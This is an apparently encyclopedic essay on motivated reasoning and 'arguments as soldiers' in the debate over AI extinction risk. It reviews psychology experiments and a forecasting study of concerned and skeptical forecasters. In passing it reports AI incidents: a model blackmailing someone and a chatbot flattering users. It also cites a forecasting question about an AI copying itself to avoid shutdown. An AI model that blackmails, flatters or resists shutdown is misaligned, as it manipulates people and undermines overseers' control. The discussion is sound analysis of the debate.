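# "Arguments as soldiers" and motivated reasoning in the debate over AI risk

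## What "arguments as soldiers" means and the psychology behind it

"Arguments as soldiers" means treating an argument as an ally or an enemy depending on which side it helps, instead of weighing it as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, introduced the phrase in a 2007 essay about politics. People have since applied it to many debates, including the one over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity.

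That quarrel has two loose camps. The concerned think AI could well cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The skeptics think this is very unlikely. Observers disagree about why the camps differ. Some blame motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered, usually without awareness, toward a conclusion one wants to reach. Others think the camps start from different premises and could write those premises down. Still others argue from practical politics that anyone who wants to change AI policy has to take a side and fight for it. All of them draw on psychology that is older than the AI debate and comes mostly from experiments on how people reason about gun control and the death penalty.

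### The essay on politics

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, published on 18 February 2007, Yudkowsky advises anyone making a point about science or clear thinking to avoid examples from current politics. He cites a standard puzzle from AI research. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are, and Richard Nixon was both, so was Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle is meant to illustrate reasoning with conflicting general rules, but it distracts a Republican student from that lesson. Once people know which side they are on, Yudkowsky wrote, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because doing otherwise feels "like stabbing your soldiers in the back". Even scientists who weigh evidence evenly at work can stop doing so when a question becomes partisan.

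The essay does not tell readers to stay out of politics, and in 2026 Yudkowsky called for legislation on AI. It attributes the habit of treating arguments as soldiers to instincts inherited from our distant ancestors, who could be killed for being on the wrong side of an argument. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary reasons obvious and cited no evidence for them. The explanation may be right, but its accuracy matters little here, because experiments can show whether people treat arguments this way without settling where the habit came from.

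The comparison with war was not new either. In their 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By*, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson pointed out that English speakers describe argument in military terms, such as attacking a position, defending a claim or shooting down an objection. They argued that the metaphor shapes how people argue as well as how they talk about it. *Arguments as soldiers*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, presents his phrase as another label for their metaphor and adds that the metaphor is at the core of adversarial debate in politics, law and academia. A defense lawyer who concedes nothing is doing the job properly, because somebody else will weigh both cases. The same approach causes trouble when people decide what to believe, because each person then has to be both advocate and judge. Julia Galef built her 2021 book *The Scout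 Mindset* on this contrast. In her terms, a person in soldier mindset defends beliefs against threats, while a person in scout mindset wants an accurate map and is glad to find a mistake in it.

### A shop for banned products

Two weeks later, on 3 March 2007, Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed shops allowed to sell otherwise banned products. Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments for this, including individual liberty and officials' career incentive to ban everything. But he replied that some poor, honest mother of five without much education will buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis at such a shop and die.

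Some listeners took this as an argument for regulation. Yudkowsky protested that he had only made a prediction, and one that a sane person should accept whatever they think of the shops. A supporter of the shops can agree that she will die and did not deserve it, and still say the shops should open because the benefits outweigh deaths like hers. But he saw people denying that their preferred policy had any downside. Some libertarians, he suggested, would say that a buyer who ignores a clear warning label deserves what she gets, so her death doesn't count against the shops. People who trust regulators to choose rationally in consumers' interests likewise treat regulation as having no downside.

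His listeners had a point, however. Deaths caused by the shops would be some reason to oppose them, and in ordinary conversation people seldom mention such a harm without a purpose. If the listeners made a mistake, it was to take his mention of one harm as a judgment against the whole policy.

The example relies on a distinction between questions of fact and questions of policy. A factual claim is either true or false, so the strong evidence on a factual question (Yudkowsky's case is whether life on Earth arose by natural selection) should fall mostly on one side. This follows from the Bayesian account of evidence. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain tonic is poisonous. That is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and in odds it is 1 to 4. A laboratory test then comes back positive. The test is positive for 80 percent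 of poisonous tonics and 10 percent of harmless ones, so the result is eight times as likely if the tonic is poisonous. Eight is the Bayes factor, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 4 by eight gives 8 to 4, a probability of about 67 percent.

If the tonic is harmless, a result this misleading turns up one time in ten. In general, evidence with a Bayes factor of eight or more in favor of a false claim can appear at most one time in eight, so strong evidence tends to favor the true side, though there can be weak evidence on both. Someone who treats arguments as soldiers chooses the Bayes factor after checking which side the evidence helps. But two people can disagree without doing this. A man who began at 1 percent and trusts the same test ends at odds of 8 to 99, or about 7.5 percent, and neither he nor the woman at 67 percent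 has mishandled the result.

Policies are different because an action has many consequences, and there is no reason to expect them all to be good or all bad. Yudkowsky suspected that someone who sees a policy debate as one-sided is probably treating the drawbacks of a favored policy as enemy soldiers. He also warned against assuming that the wise course is an even compromise between the two positions that get the most airtime. Some policies are much better than their rivals, and if none were, nobody could choose between them. But he complained that people think the balance of benefits and drawbacks is much more lopsided than it is.

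In the AI debate, whether AI could cause human extinction is a question of fact, although the evidence on it is indirect, and whether to slow development is a question of policy. A person's answer to the first doesn't determine their answer to the second. Someone who thinks the danger is real may still oppose a slowdown because they expect it to fail or to put a more reckless developer ahead, while someone who thinks the danger is small may support one as a precaution with few downsides. For either of them, the factual question may or may not be a crux, which is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

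### Wanting, believing and lying

The phrase describes how people argue but not why they argue that way. The most influential psychological answer came from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of several decades of experiments. Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal people bring to a question. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person calls up. A student who wants to believe she will do well academically may remember more of her successes than her failures, then construct a theory about why her personality suits her to study. She does not notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that on another day she might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrowed the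 term "illusion of objectivity" for this.

Motivated reasoning has limits. Kunda argues that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they have to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Accuracy goals also reduce bias in some cases. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less of certain biases, but only if they were told they would have to before seeing the information.

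Confirmation bias is a broader idea that means favoring what one already believes when seeking, judging or remembering evidence, and motivated reasoning is one of several causes. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a LessWrong post of May 2026 by a former researcher on cognitive bias, gives an example in which nobody has anything at stake. Psychologists ask people to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back" by turning over some of four cards. The card showing an even number is worth turning, since a vowel behind it would break the rule. Across 228 experiments, only about a quarter of people chose the equivalent card, because they were looking for cases that fit the rule. Motivated reasoning can also run against what someone already believes, as when a patient who believes a grim diagnosis looks for reasons to doubt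 it.

Lying is different from motivated reasoning. A spokesman who knows about a drawback and keeps quiet is choosing his evidence on purpose. The same post notes that people sometimes call this motivated reasoning too, but psychologists reserve the term for a bias that the reasoner does not notice. To an observer, the spokesman, a sincere partisan and someone who merely started from a different prior can all sound the same. The difficulty of telling motivated reasoning from a difference in priors has troubled the research from the beginning.

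### The death penalty experiment

In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding the opposite. For each study, students first read a card giving only the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read a second card describing the method and criticisms of it, rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining those ratings, and again rated the change in their views.

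Students preferred the study they agreed with. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same material, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

The experiment's tables show that after reading only the results, both camps moved toward the death penalty when the study found deterrence and away from it when the study did not. Summaries usually omit this. Each camp reported moving further toward its own side, whichever study it had just read, only after the second card, which gave the methods and criticisms. That fits Kunda's account fairly well, since the methods and criticisms gave students material for a justification.

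The experiment has two weaknesses. First, it relied on the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed, and replications that measured support before and after have found no polarization. Second, it did not randomly assign students to different amounts of evidence, so it could not isolate the effect of the evidence. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original procedure and analysis with 118 people recruited online and found the same pattern. But those 118 were part of a larger experiment, with 686 participants according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, that randomly assigned people to read studies for deterrence, against it, or both. Comparing the randomly assigned groups showed that people did not move against the evidence. Reading two pro-deterrence studies instead of two anti-deterrence ones raised support for the death penalty by an estimated 0.68 scale points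 among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, although the separate estimates for opponents were too small to distinguish from zero.

The finding that people rate studies in a biased way has held up, but the claim that balanced evidence drives people apart has much weaker support. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao had already concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently. It seems people can think poorly of a study and still let it shift their views a little.

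### How people attack an unwelcome argument

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked more closely at what happens while people read. They ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They used arguments from real interest groups and parties because they expected these to provoke more feeling than the dry material in earlier work. They repeatedly told participants to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

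In one task, each student rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against. Students with strong views, and those who scored well on a test of political knowledge, rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable third and those with the weakest views showed little or no such effect overall. A computer also timed the students' reading without their knowledge. On average, they spent only a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, which fell just short of statistical significance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25 to 50 percent more time.

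The second experiment suggests how they used the extra time. Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts about four of the arguments. The students wrote more about opposing arguments than friendly ones, and nearly all their thoughts about the opposing arguments were attacks. Despite the instructions, they almost never steelmanned, which means stating an opposing view in its strongest form before answering it. They mostly left friendly arguments unchallenged.

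In another task, students saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source, and could open eight to read. The more knowledgeable students chose 70 to 75 percent of theirs from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for instance, opened an average of six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Taber and Lodge also reported that attitudes grew more extreme among the knowledgeable, the committed and those who had processed the arguments in the most biased way. This time the researchers measured the change directly, by asking the same six questions before and after. But the experiments had no comparison group that read nothing, so part of the objection to the 1979 study applies here too, and the subgroups were small, around 40 people each. The ratings, reading times and choice of sources are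 stronger evidence. They are also the laboratory findings closest to what Yudkowsky described the following year.

### Claims that did not hold up

Two stronger ideas grew out of this research and became famous. The first is that correcting a false belief commonly backfires, leaving people believing it more firmly. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for this effect in three experiments. One of them asked 2,122 Americans about gun control in the weeks after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings on the subject were probably very strong. No group in any of the three experiments moved, on average, against the information it received. Guess and Coppock also describe the work of Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who ran 36 versions of the experiment that had made the backfire effect famous and found the effect in only one.

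Corrections do sometimes backfire. Two studies found that correcting a vaccine myth lowered the stated intention to vaccinate among people already averse to vaccines. But in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) could not reproduce the backfire effect found in a different vaccine study. Perhaps people harden their views only when their deepest convictions are challenged, which most experiments don't do. *Confronting core issues* tested this by having the language model GPT-3 write counterarguments tailored to the issue each participant cared about most. Attitudes polarized only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

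The second idea is that people who are good with numbers are more biased, because they are better at explaining away unwelcome data. It rests mainly on an experiment that Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Participants read a small table of results and had to say what it showed. Suppose that 25 people who used a skin cream improved and 7 got worse, while 32 people who did not use it improved and 18 got worse. The cream users did better, since 78 percent of them improved compared with 64 percent of the others, but someone who compared only the 25 with the 32 would conclude the opposite. Numerate people were more likely to read the skin cream version correctly. When the researchers presented that version's numbers as results on a gun ban, answers split along political lines, most of all among the most numerate.

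*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one independent team that had reproduced this result, six that had failed to, and three that had mixed results. The original researchers had objected that the failures came from small and unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and his coauthors therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the United States, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. This was a small step toward adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design or carry out a study together to find out why they disagree or who is right. Across five political topics, numeracy helped people read the table correctly, and it helped just as much when the right answer was unwelcome.

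Participants were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and most of that gap remained after accounting for their prior beliefs about the topic. So the ordinary bias is real, and skill with numbers neither strengthens nor removes it. This makes it hard to defend a general rule that clever people are the worst partisans, but it does not directly overturn Taber and Lodge's finding about knowledgeable students, because knowing a lot about politics is different from being good at arithmetic.

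How the evidence is presented seems to matter more. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people the same kind of table, but about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism, a topic that divides Europeans. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages next to the raw numbers reduced it substantially.

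## The view that motivated reasoning drives beliefs about AI risk

In the experiments on gun control and the death penalty, people were less critical of evidence when they liked its conclusion. Some observers think the same bias explains much of the dispute over AI risk, and each camp has accused the other of it. Bias can easily affect judgments about AI risk because the evidence is indirect, nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against earlier cases, and many of the people making forecasts have built careers or friendships around a particular answer.

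### The accusations

Critics of the AI industry usually point first to money. Someone whose salary and shares depend on AI has good reason to want the arguments that it is dangerous to be wrong, and so does a researcher who has spent ten years on the technology. Hope may matter as much as money. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd, a former researcher on cognitive bias, includes the wish for a bright future among the possible motives. Herd favors slowing AI down but shares that wish. He wrote in the comments under his post that if the risk were only 1 percent he would "roll the dice", partly so that he and the people he loves could enjoy the future AI might bring.

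People also look harder for flaws in conclusions that frighten them. Herd describes a 2002 experiment by Dawson and colleagues that used a card puzzle in which most people look only for cases that fit a rule. When the rule implied that participants might die early, or supported an unflattering stereotype about them, about half looked properly for a case that would break it, compared with roughly 15 percent otherwise. A prediction that AI will kill everyone is similarly unwelcome, so we should expect many people to test it hard. But the participants with a motive also did better at the puzzle, so people who want to find a flaw in the prediction may find a real one.

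The blogger titotal, a skeptic, has argued that few people are motivated to write careful criticism of AI risk claims. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to spend months on the argument, while someone who thinks the idea is silly usually spends their time on other things. The skeptics who do write at length may therefore have some further motive, such as disliking "doomers". Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, similarly complained that the skeptical writers people recommended to him were nearly all independent bloggers like himself and seldom worked for major publications. If titotal is right, the published arguments could favor the view that AI is dangerous even if nobody reasoned badly, because people who hold that view wrote more of them.

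People concerned about AI risk also face accusations of motivated reasoning. Herd mentions attachment to a theory, membership in a group, and pride in being farsighted or willing to face doom. People who have won friends and respect by warning about AI could lose some of both if they decided they had been wrong.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, without questioning its supporters' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals alien to ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that the book offers parables instead of evidence and makes no predictions that anyone could test on weaker systems, and they compare its method to theology. They published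 the essay through their AI company, Mechanize, so they have a stake in the debate, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

Their main example is how the book treats the behavior of existing AIs, since good and bad behavior both seem to fit its theory. The book's online appendix lists incidents such as a model blackmailing someone and a chatbot flattering its users, and presents them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are thoroughly human. When chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence about their goals, because developers trained them to sound friendly whatever those goals are.

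A theory like that would suit a motivated reasoner, who would never have to give it up. But it is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because claims about machines that don't exist yet are hard to test whoever makes them. If friendly chatbots are equally likely whether or not later systems will be dangerous, they support neither side. Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting AI systems of hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. That may be a good argument for a low prior, but it isn't evidence about whether Yudkowsky wants to be right.

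### How small biases might add up

In typical experiments, people rate evidence they like about 8 to 16 percent more highly than evidence they dislike. Herd argues that even a bias this small is worth worrying about, because it enters at several stages of thought and each stage builds on the results of the last.

The first stage is choosing how to frame the question. Herd compares two careful thinkers about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5 percent, which he later raised to 10. Soares listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, thought each unlikely, and put the chance of doom above 90 percent. Herd can make both framings agree with his own estimate, but it takes effort. Someone who never tries the other framing may dismiss arguments that make good sense within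 it.

People then choose which evidence to look at, judge it, and later remember some of it. They may remember the other side's most irritating argument rather than its best one, so when they rehearse the debate in private, they keep answering a weak argument. Bias also enters all four stages through other people. We trust experts partly because they agree with us, and then we adopt their framings, reading lists and judgments, along with any bias in them.

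Herd also thinks expertise offers less protection here than in other fields. He cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable only where the environment is regular and the expert gets plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players work under these conditions, but people forecasting the effects of superhuman AI get almost no feedback.

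To estimate the total, Herd writes each bias as a Bayes factor, as though it were extra evidence for the favored side. These are his numbers for a "typical thinker", whom he models on the average participant in a study:

| Stage | Own bias | Bias through trusted peers | Basis for the "own bias" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | A guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Studies of which articles people choose to read |
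| Judging evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Studies of how people rate evidence |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Memory studies, some of which found no bias or the reverse |

The four numbers for a person's own bias multiply to about 2.93 and the four for peers to 3.08, for a combined 9.01. To allow for biases that push in different directions, Herd keeps only 70 percent of the excess over one, which gives 1 + 0.7 × 8.01, or about 6.6. Someone whose evidence warrants even odds therefore ends up at 6.6 to 1, a probability of about 87 percent. (Herd's table prints 0.86 because it truncates rather than rounds.) For a scientist who reads both sides but sticks to a favorite framing, the same method gives about 70 percent.

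The bias could push either way. If the model is right, a typical thinker who hopes AI is safe would put the chance of catastrophe at 13 percent, and one who has the same evidence but is invested in AI being dangerous would put it at 87 percent.

### Problems with the estimate

Herd acknowledges that the estimate is rough and invites readers to put in their own numbers. He calls the framing figures a "pure wild guess" and bases the peer column mostly on the assumption that trusted people add about as much bias as one's own mind does. The 0.7 discount is also a guess. Using only the three numbers that have some experimental basis gives a product of 2.34, which the same discount reduces to 1.94, moving the typical thinker from 50 percent to 66 percent. If all eight numbers are used but the 0.7 is applied to the logarithm of their product, which is arguably the more natural way to discount factors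 that multiply, the typical thinker ends up at 82 percent.

A more basic problem is that even the measured numbers are not Bayes factors. The 1.9 comes from experiments in which people chose articles, usually from a list of titles, and had nearly twice the odds of picking one they expected to agree with. How far this distorts belief depends on what the articles contain. Suppose every article has a Bayes factor of 1.2 for the side it supports. Someone who reads 19 articles for their own side and 10 against it gets a net factor of 1.2 to the ninth power, or about 5.2. But if the 19 articles all repeat one piece of evidence and the 10 all repeat another, the evidence cancels out, and the same reader, on noticing the repetition, should not change their belief at all. Herd also concedes that specialists usually know the main arguments on both sides already, so for them selection would have to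 mean something else, such as which arguments they take seriously.

Ratings have a similar weakness, because they don't measure how much a study changes someone's beliefs. A person who gives a congenial study 4 points out of 7 instead of 3.5 doesn't necessarily multiply the odds of its conclusion by 1.12. In the death penalty research, people rated unwelcome studies harshly, but on average their beliefs did not shift away from those studies' conclusions.

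The model also leaves out double counting and outside correction. Double counting happens when someone adopts an expert's opinion and then treats a third person, who adopted it from the same expert, as independent support. Herd thinks this may be a serious problem, and including it would make the total larger. Including outside correction would make the total smaller. In the three experiments of *Facts Over Partisanship*, participants at first relied more on sources from their own political side, but the bias shrank or even reversed once feedback showed them which sources were reliable. AI forecasters get feedback on short-term predictions about what models can do, but none on predictions about extinction.

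Herd has a good argument that biases pushing the same way accumulate, but his 87 percent figure is an illustration of how that could work, not a measurement.

### An experiment on attitudes to AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested for this kind of bias in reasoning about AI. They recruited German adults from an online panel, using quotas for age, gender, education and region. Participants first said how they felt about AI, such as whether they found it impressive or sinister, and whether they wanted the government to regulate it more strictly. They then read small tables of invented results, like the skin cream table, and said which of two methods had done better. In one study, 1,692 people read a table on parking permits. In the other, 2,464 people read tables on self-driving cars and on predicting which released prisoners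 would commit another serious crime.

In the parking table, 348 applicants were satisfied with one method and 98 were dissatisfied, compared with 202 and 41 for the other. The second method did better, with 83 percent satisfied against 78 percent for the first. Some participants saw the methods labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Others saw the same figures attributed to human clerks and an AI, and the researchers varied which of the two did better.

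With neutral labels, people's feelings about AI made no difference to their answers on parking permits. With the real labels, people whose feelings strongly favored the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose feelings strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for self-driving cars were similar. On the prisoner table, unwelcome results lowered accuracy but welcome ones did not raise it. Views on regulation mattered much less. They had a clear effect only on the prisoner table, where an unwelcome result cut accuracy by up to 15 points.

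Both enthusiasts and critics of AI misread figures they disliked, which fits the accusations of motivated reasoning in both directions. But participants found the task hard. In the parking study they chose correctly only 52 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and someone who can't make sense of a table may answer from a general opinion of AI. The questionnaire also mixed feelings with beliefs, asking both whether AI makes errors and whether people find it sinister. Someone who expects AI to make errors has a prior belief about its performance and may not care how the comparison comes out. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that some people may have distrusted the data.

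The experiment has limited bearing on beliefs about catastrophe. It is some evidence that people who like or dislike AI will misread the results of, say, a safety test. But every table had a right answer that anyone could work out, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake in the answer. No such table exists for the outcomes of building superhuman AI. This lack of feedback may let bias influence beliefs more, as Herd argues, but an experiment on parking permits can't show how much bias contributes to anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

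### Does the accusation answer anything?

An obvious objection is that anyone can accuse an opponent of motivated reasoning, and the accusation doesn't refute the opponent's argument. A skeptic can call Yudkowsky a prophet protecting his following, and Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that the skeptic owns shares, without either side saying anything about AI. Barnett and colleagues would profit if AI turned out to be safe. They also argue that evolution is a poor guide to how AI training will turn out, because evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. Someone who rejects this argument has to say what is wrong with it, and knowing who pays Barnett and colleagues doesn't help with that.

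That is right about arguments a reader can check. But most people can't check the technical ones and have to decide whom to trust, so motives matter. A company's statement that its own model is safe should count for less than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain, partly because the company may have left out unfavorable results. This discount weakens the statement but doesn't turn it into evidence of danger, and it applies to both camps. Herd accepts this and concludes that nearly everyone is too confident. A commenter on his post objected that some people are not confident enough and that the goal should be calibration, meaning that things a person thinks 70 percent likely should happen about 70 percent of the time. Herd agreed but suspected that few people are underconfident.

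### Telling a motive from a prior

The political scientist Andrew Little raises a harder objection in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025), which proves that a motivated reasoner can be impossible to tell from an unbiased one. Many studies use something like party membership as a stand-in for people's motives and do not measure their prior beliefs. Whatever pattern of beliefs such a study finds, an unbiased reasoner with some other set of priors would produce exactly the same pattern.

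Suppose a woman's evidence supports odds of 1 to 4 that AI will be catastrophic, but she is attached to the idea and settles on even odds. A man reaches even odds with no such attachment. Both then read a report with a Bayes factor of 3 and end up at 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Later evidence will also move them by the same amount, so watching them update will never reveal which of them was biased. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) notes that when a motive affects only the prior, nearly any experiment will miss it. Likewise, an observer can't distinguish Herd's typical thinker, whom bias has pushed to 87 percent, from a person who started with odds 6.6 times higher.

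People who expect AI to be safe are more willing to build it, so AI developers would worry less than their critics even if money had never influenced anyone's beliefs. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers bias from that difference.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by controlling what people know or what they want. In four studies with 4,010 people, *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) compared participants who judged the methods of politically relevant research without knowing its results with others who knew them. The ratings from participants who didn't know the results served as a baseline. Those who knew the results rated the methods much lower when the findings went against their politics. Some of that could be reasonable, because a surprising result may mean that something went wrong. But the researchers also measured prior beliefs, and found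 that people's preferences had a separate effect.

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that made people's prior beliefs irrelevant. He asked people for a number they thought the true answer to a question was equally likely to be above or below. A source of unknown reliability then told them the answer was above or below that number. Since they considered both equally likely, neither message gave them a reason to trust the source more. On politically charged questions, they still tended to trust it more when it told them what they wanted to hear.

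To create a motive for bias, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, gave American participants a fake personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because assignment was random, the teams did not differ in what they already knew. Yet in two experiments with a total of 1,411 people, participants accepted statements that flattered their new team more readily than statements that didn't. The effect was small, but the motive was also weak, because no participant's job or friendships depended on their team.

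These experiments rebut the claim that apparent motivated reasoning might always be just a difference in priors. They don't show that motivated reasoning is present in any particular dispute, and Little and Nunnari found that it can be absent where most people would expect it. Their test used the order of evidence, which should not matter to an unbiased reasoner, who multiplies the same odds by the same factors either way. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans real ballot proposals, each with a reason for or against it and a list of politicians from one party who supported it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reason, the endorsement should have more effect when it comes first, but it did not. Participants did rate reasons that agreed with their existing views about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, which researchers in many earlier studies would have counted as motivated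 reasoning.

In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the politicians and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against it. The gap was nearly 12 percent among people who knew their side from the start. Preparing to argue seems to have changed how they processed the information.

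If the result carries over to AI, people who debate AI risk in public, in either camp, are the most at risk of motivated reasoning, and belonging to a camp may matter less than having to defend it. None of these experiments asked about AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's study brought concerned and skeptical forecasters together but did not assign them sides at random. The same design would work for AI, though. Researchers could give people the results of an AI safety test and tell half of them beforehand, and half afterward, which side they would have to argue.

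## The view that the two sides disagree over premises they can state

Little proved that an outsider usually can't tell a motive from a prior, but researchers can ask the people in the dispute to explain their reasoning. If the two sides differ over premises, each should be able to state its own, describe the other's fairly, and name evidence that would change its mind.

### Eight weeks of argument

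In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration between 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, chosen with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute published the results in March 2024, and they appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

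Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The skeptics also read the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the skeptics' arguments.

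To check whether the two sides had misunderstood each other, the researchers asked each participant for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned attributed much the same arguments to the skeptics. The skeptics knew that their opponents worried about careless developers and about the unsolved problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One skeptic, writing in the voice of the concerned, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

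Taber and Lodge's students almost never managed this, but nobody had asked them to summarize the other side. These participants were paid to try, and the researchers themselves judged the summaries by comparing the lists. The result makes it unlikely that the groups disagreed because they didn't understand each other, and it is evidence against the cruder kind of soldiering. But a good trial lawyer can also state the opposing case, and someone can understand an argument perfectly and still give it too little weight because of the side it helps.

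### Why no single question closed the gap

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events that would or would not happen by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about catastrophe if it happened. The researchers worked out what they would think if it didn't. These are the median answers to four of the questions:

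| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
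| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Learning the answer to the question in the top row would narrow the gap between the camps the most. The question was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would make such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

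Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent therefore can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already adds 0.1 percent to the average. The median skeptic gave the METR finding a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030.

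Measuring the change in percentage points also makes the skeptics look more stubborn than they were. Going from 0.1 to 1 percent implies a Bayes factor of about ten, which is a large update, yet it leaves the median skeptic 24 points below the median concerned participant. The concerned participants would hardly move. Their median was 25 percent if METR made the finding and 22.8 percent if it did not, which lends some support to Barnett and colleagues' complaint that fears of AI are hard to test.

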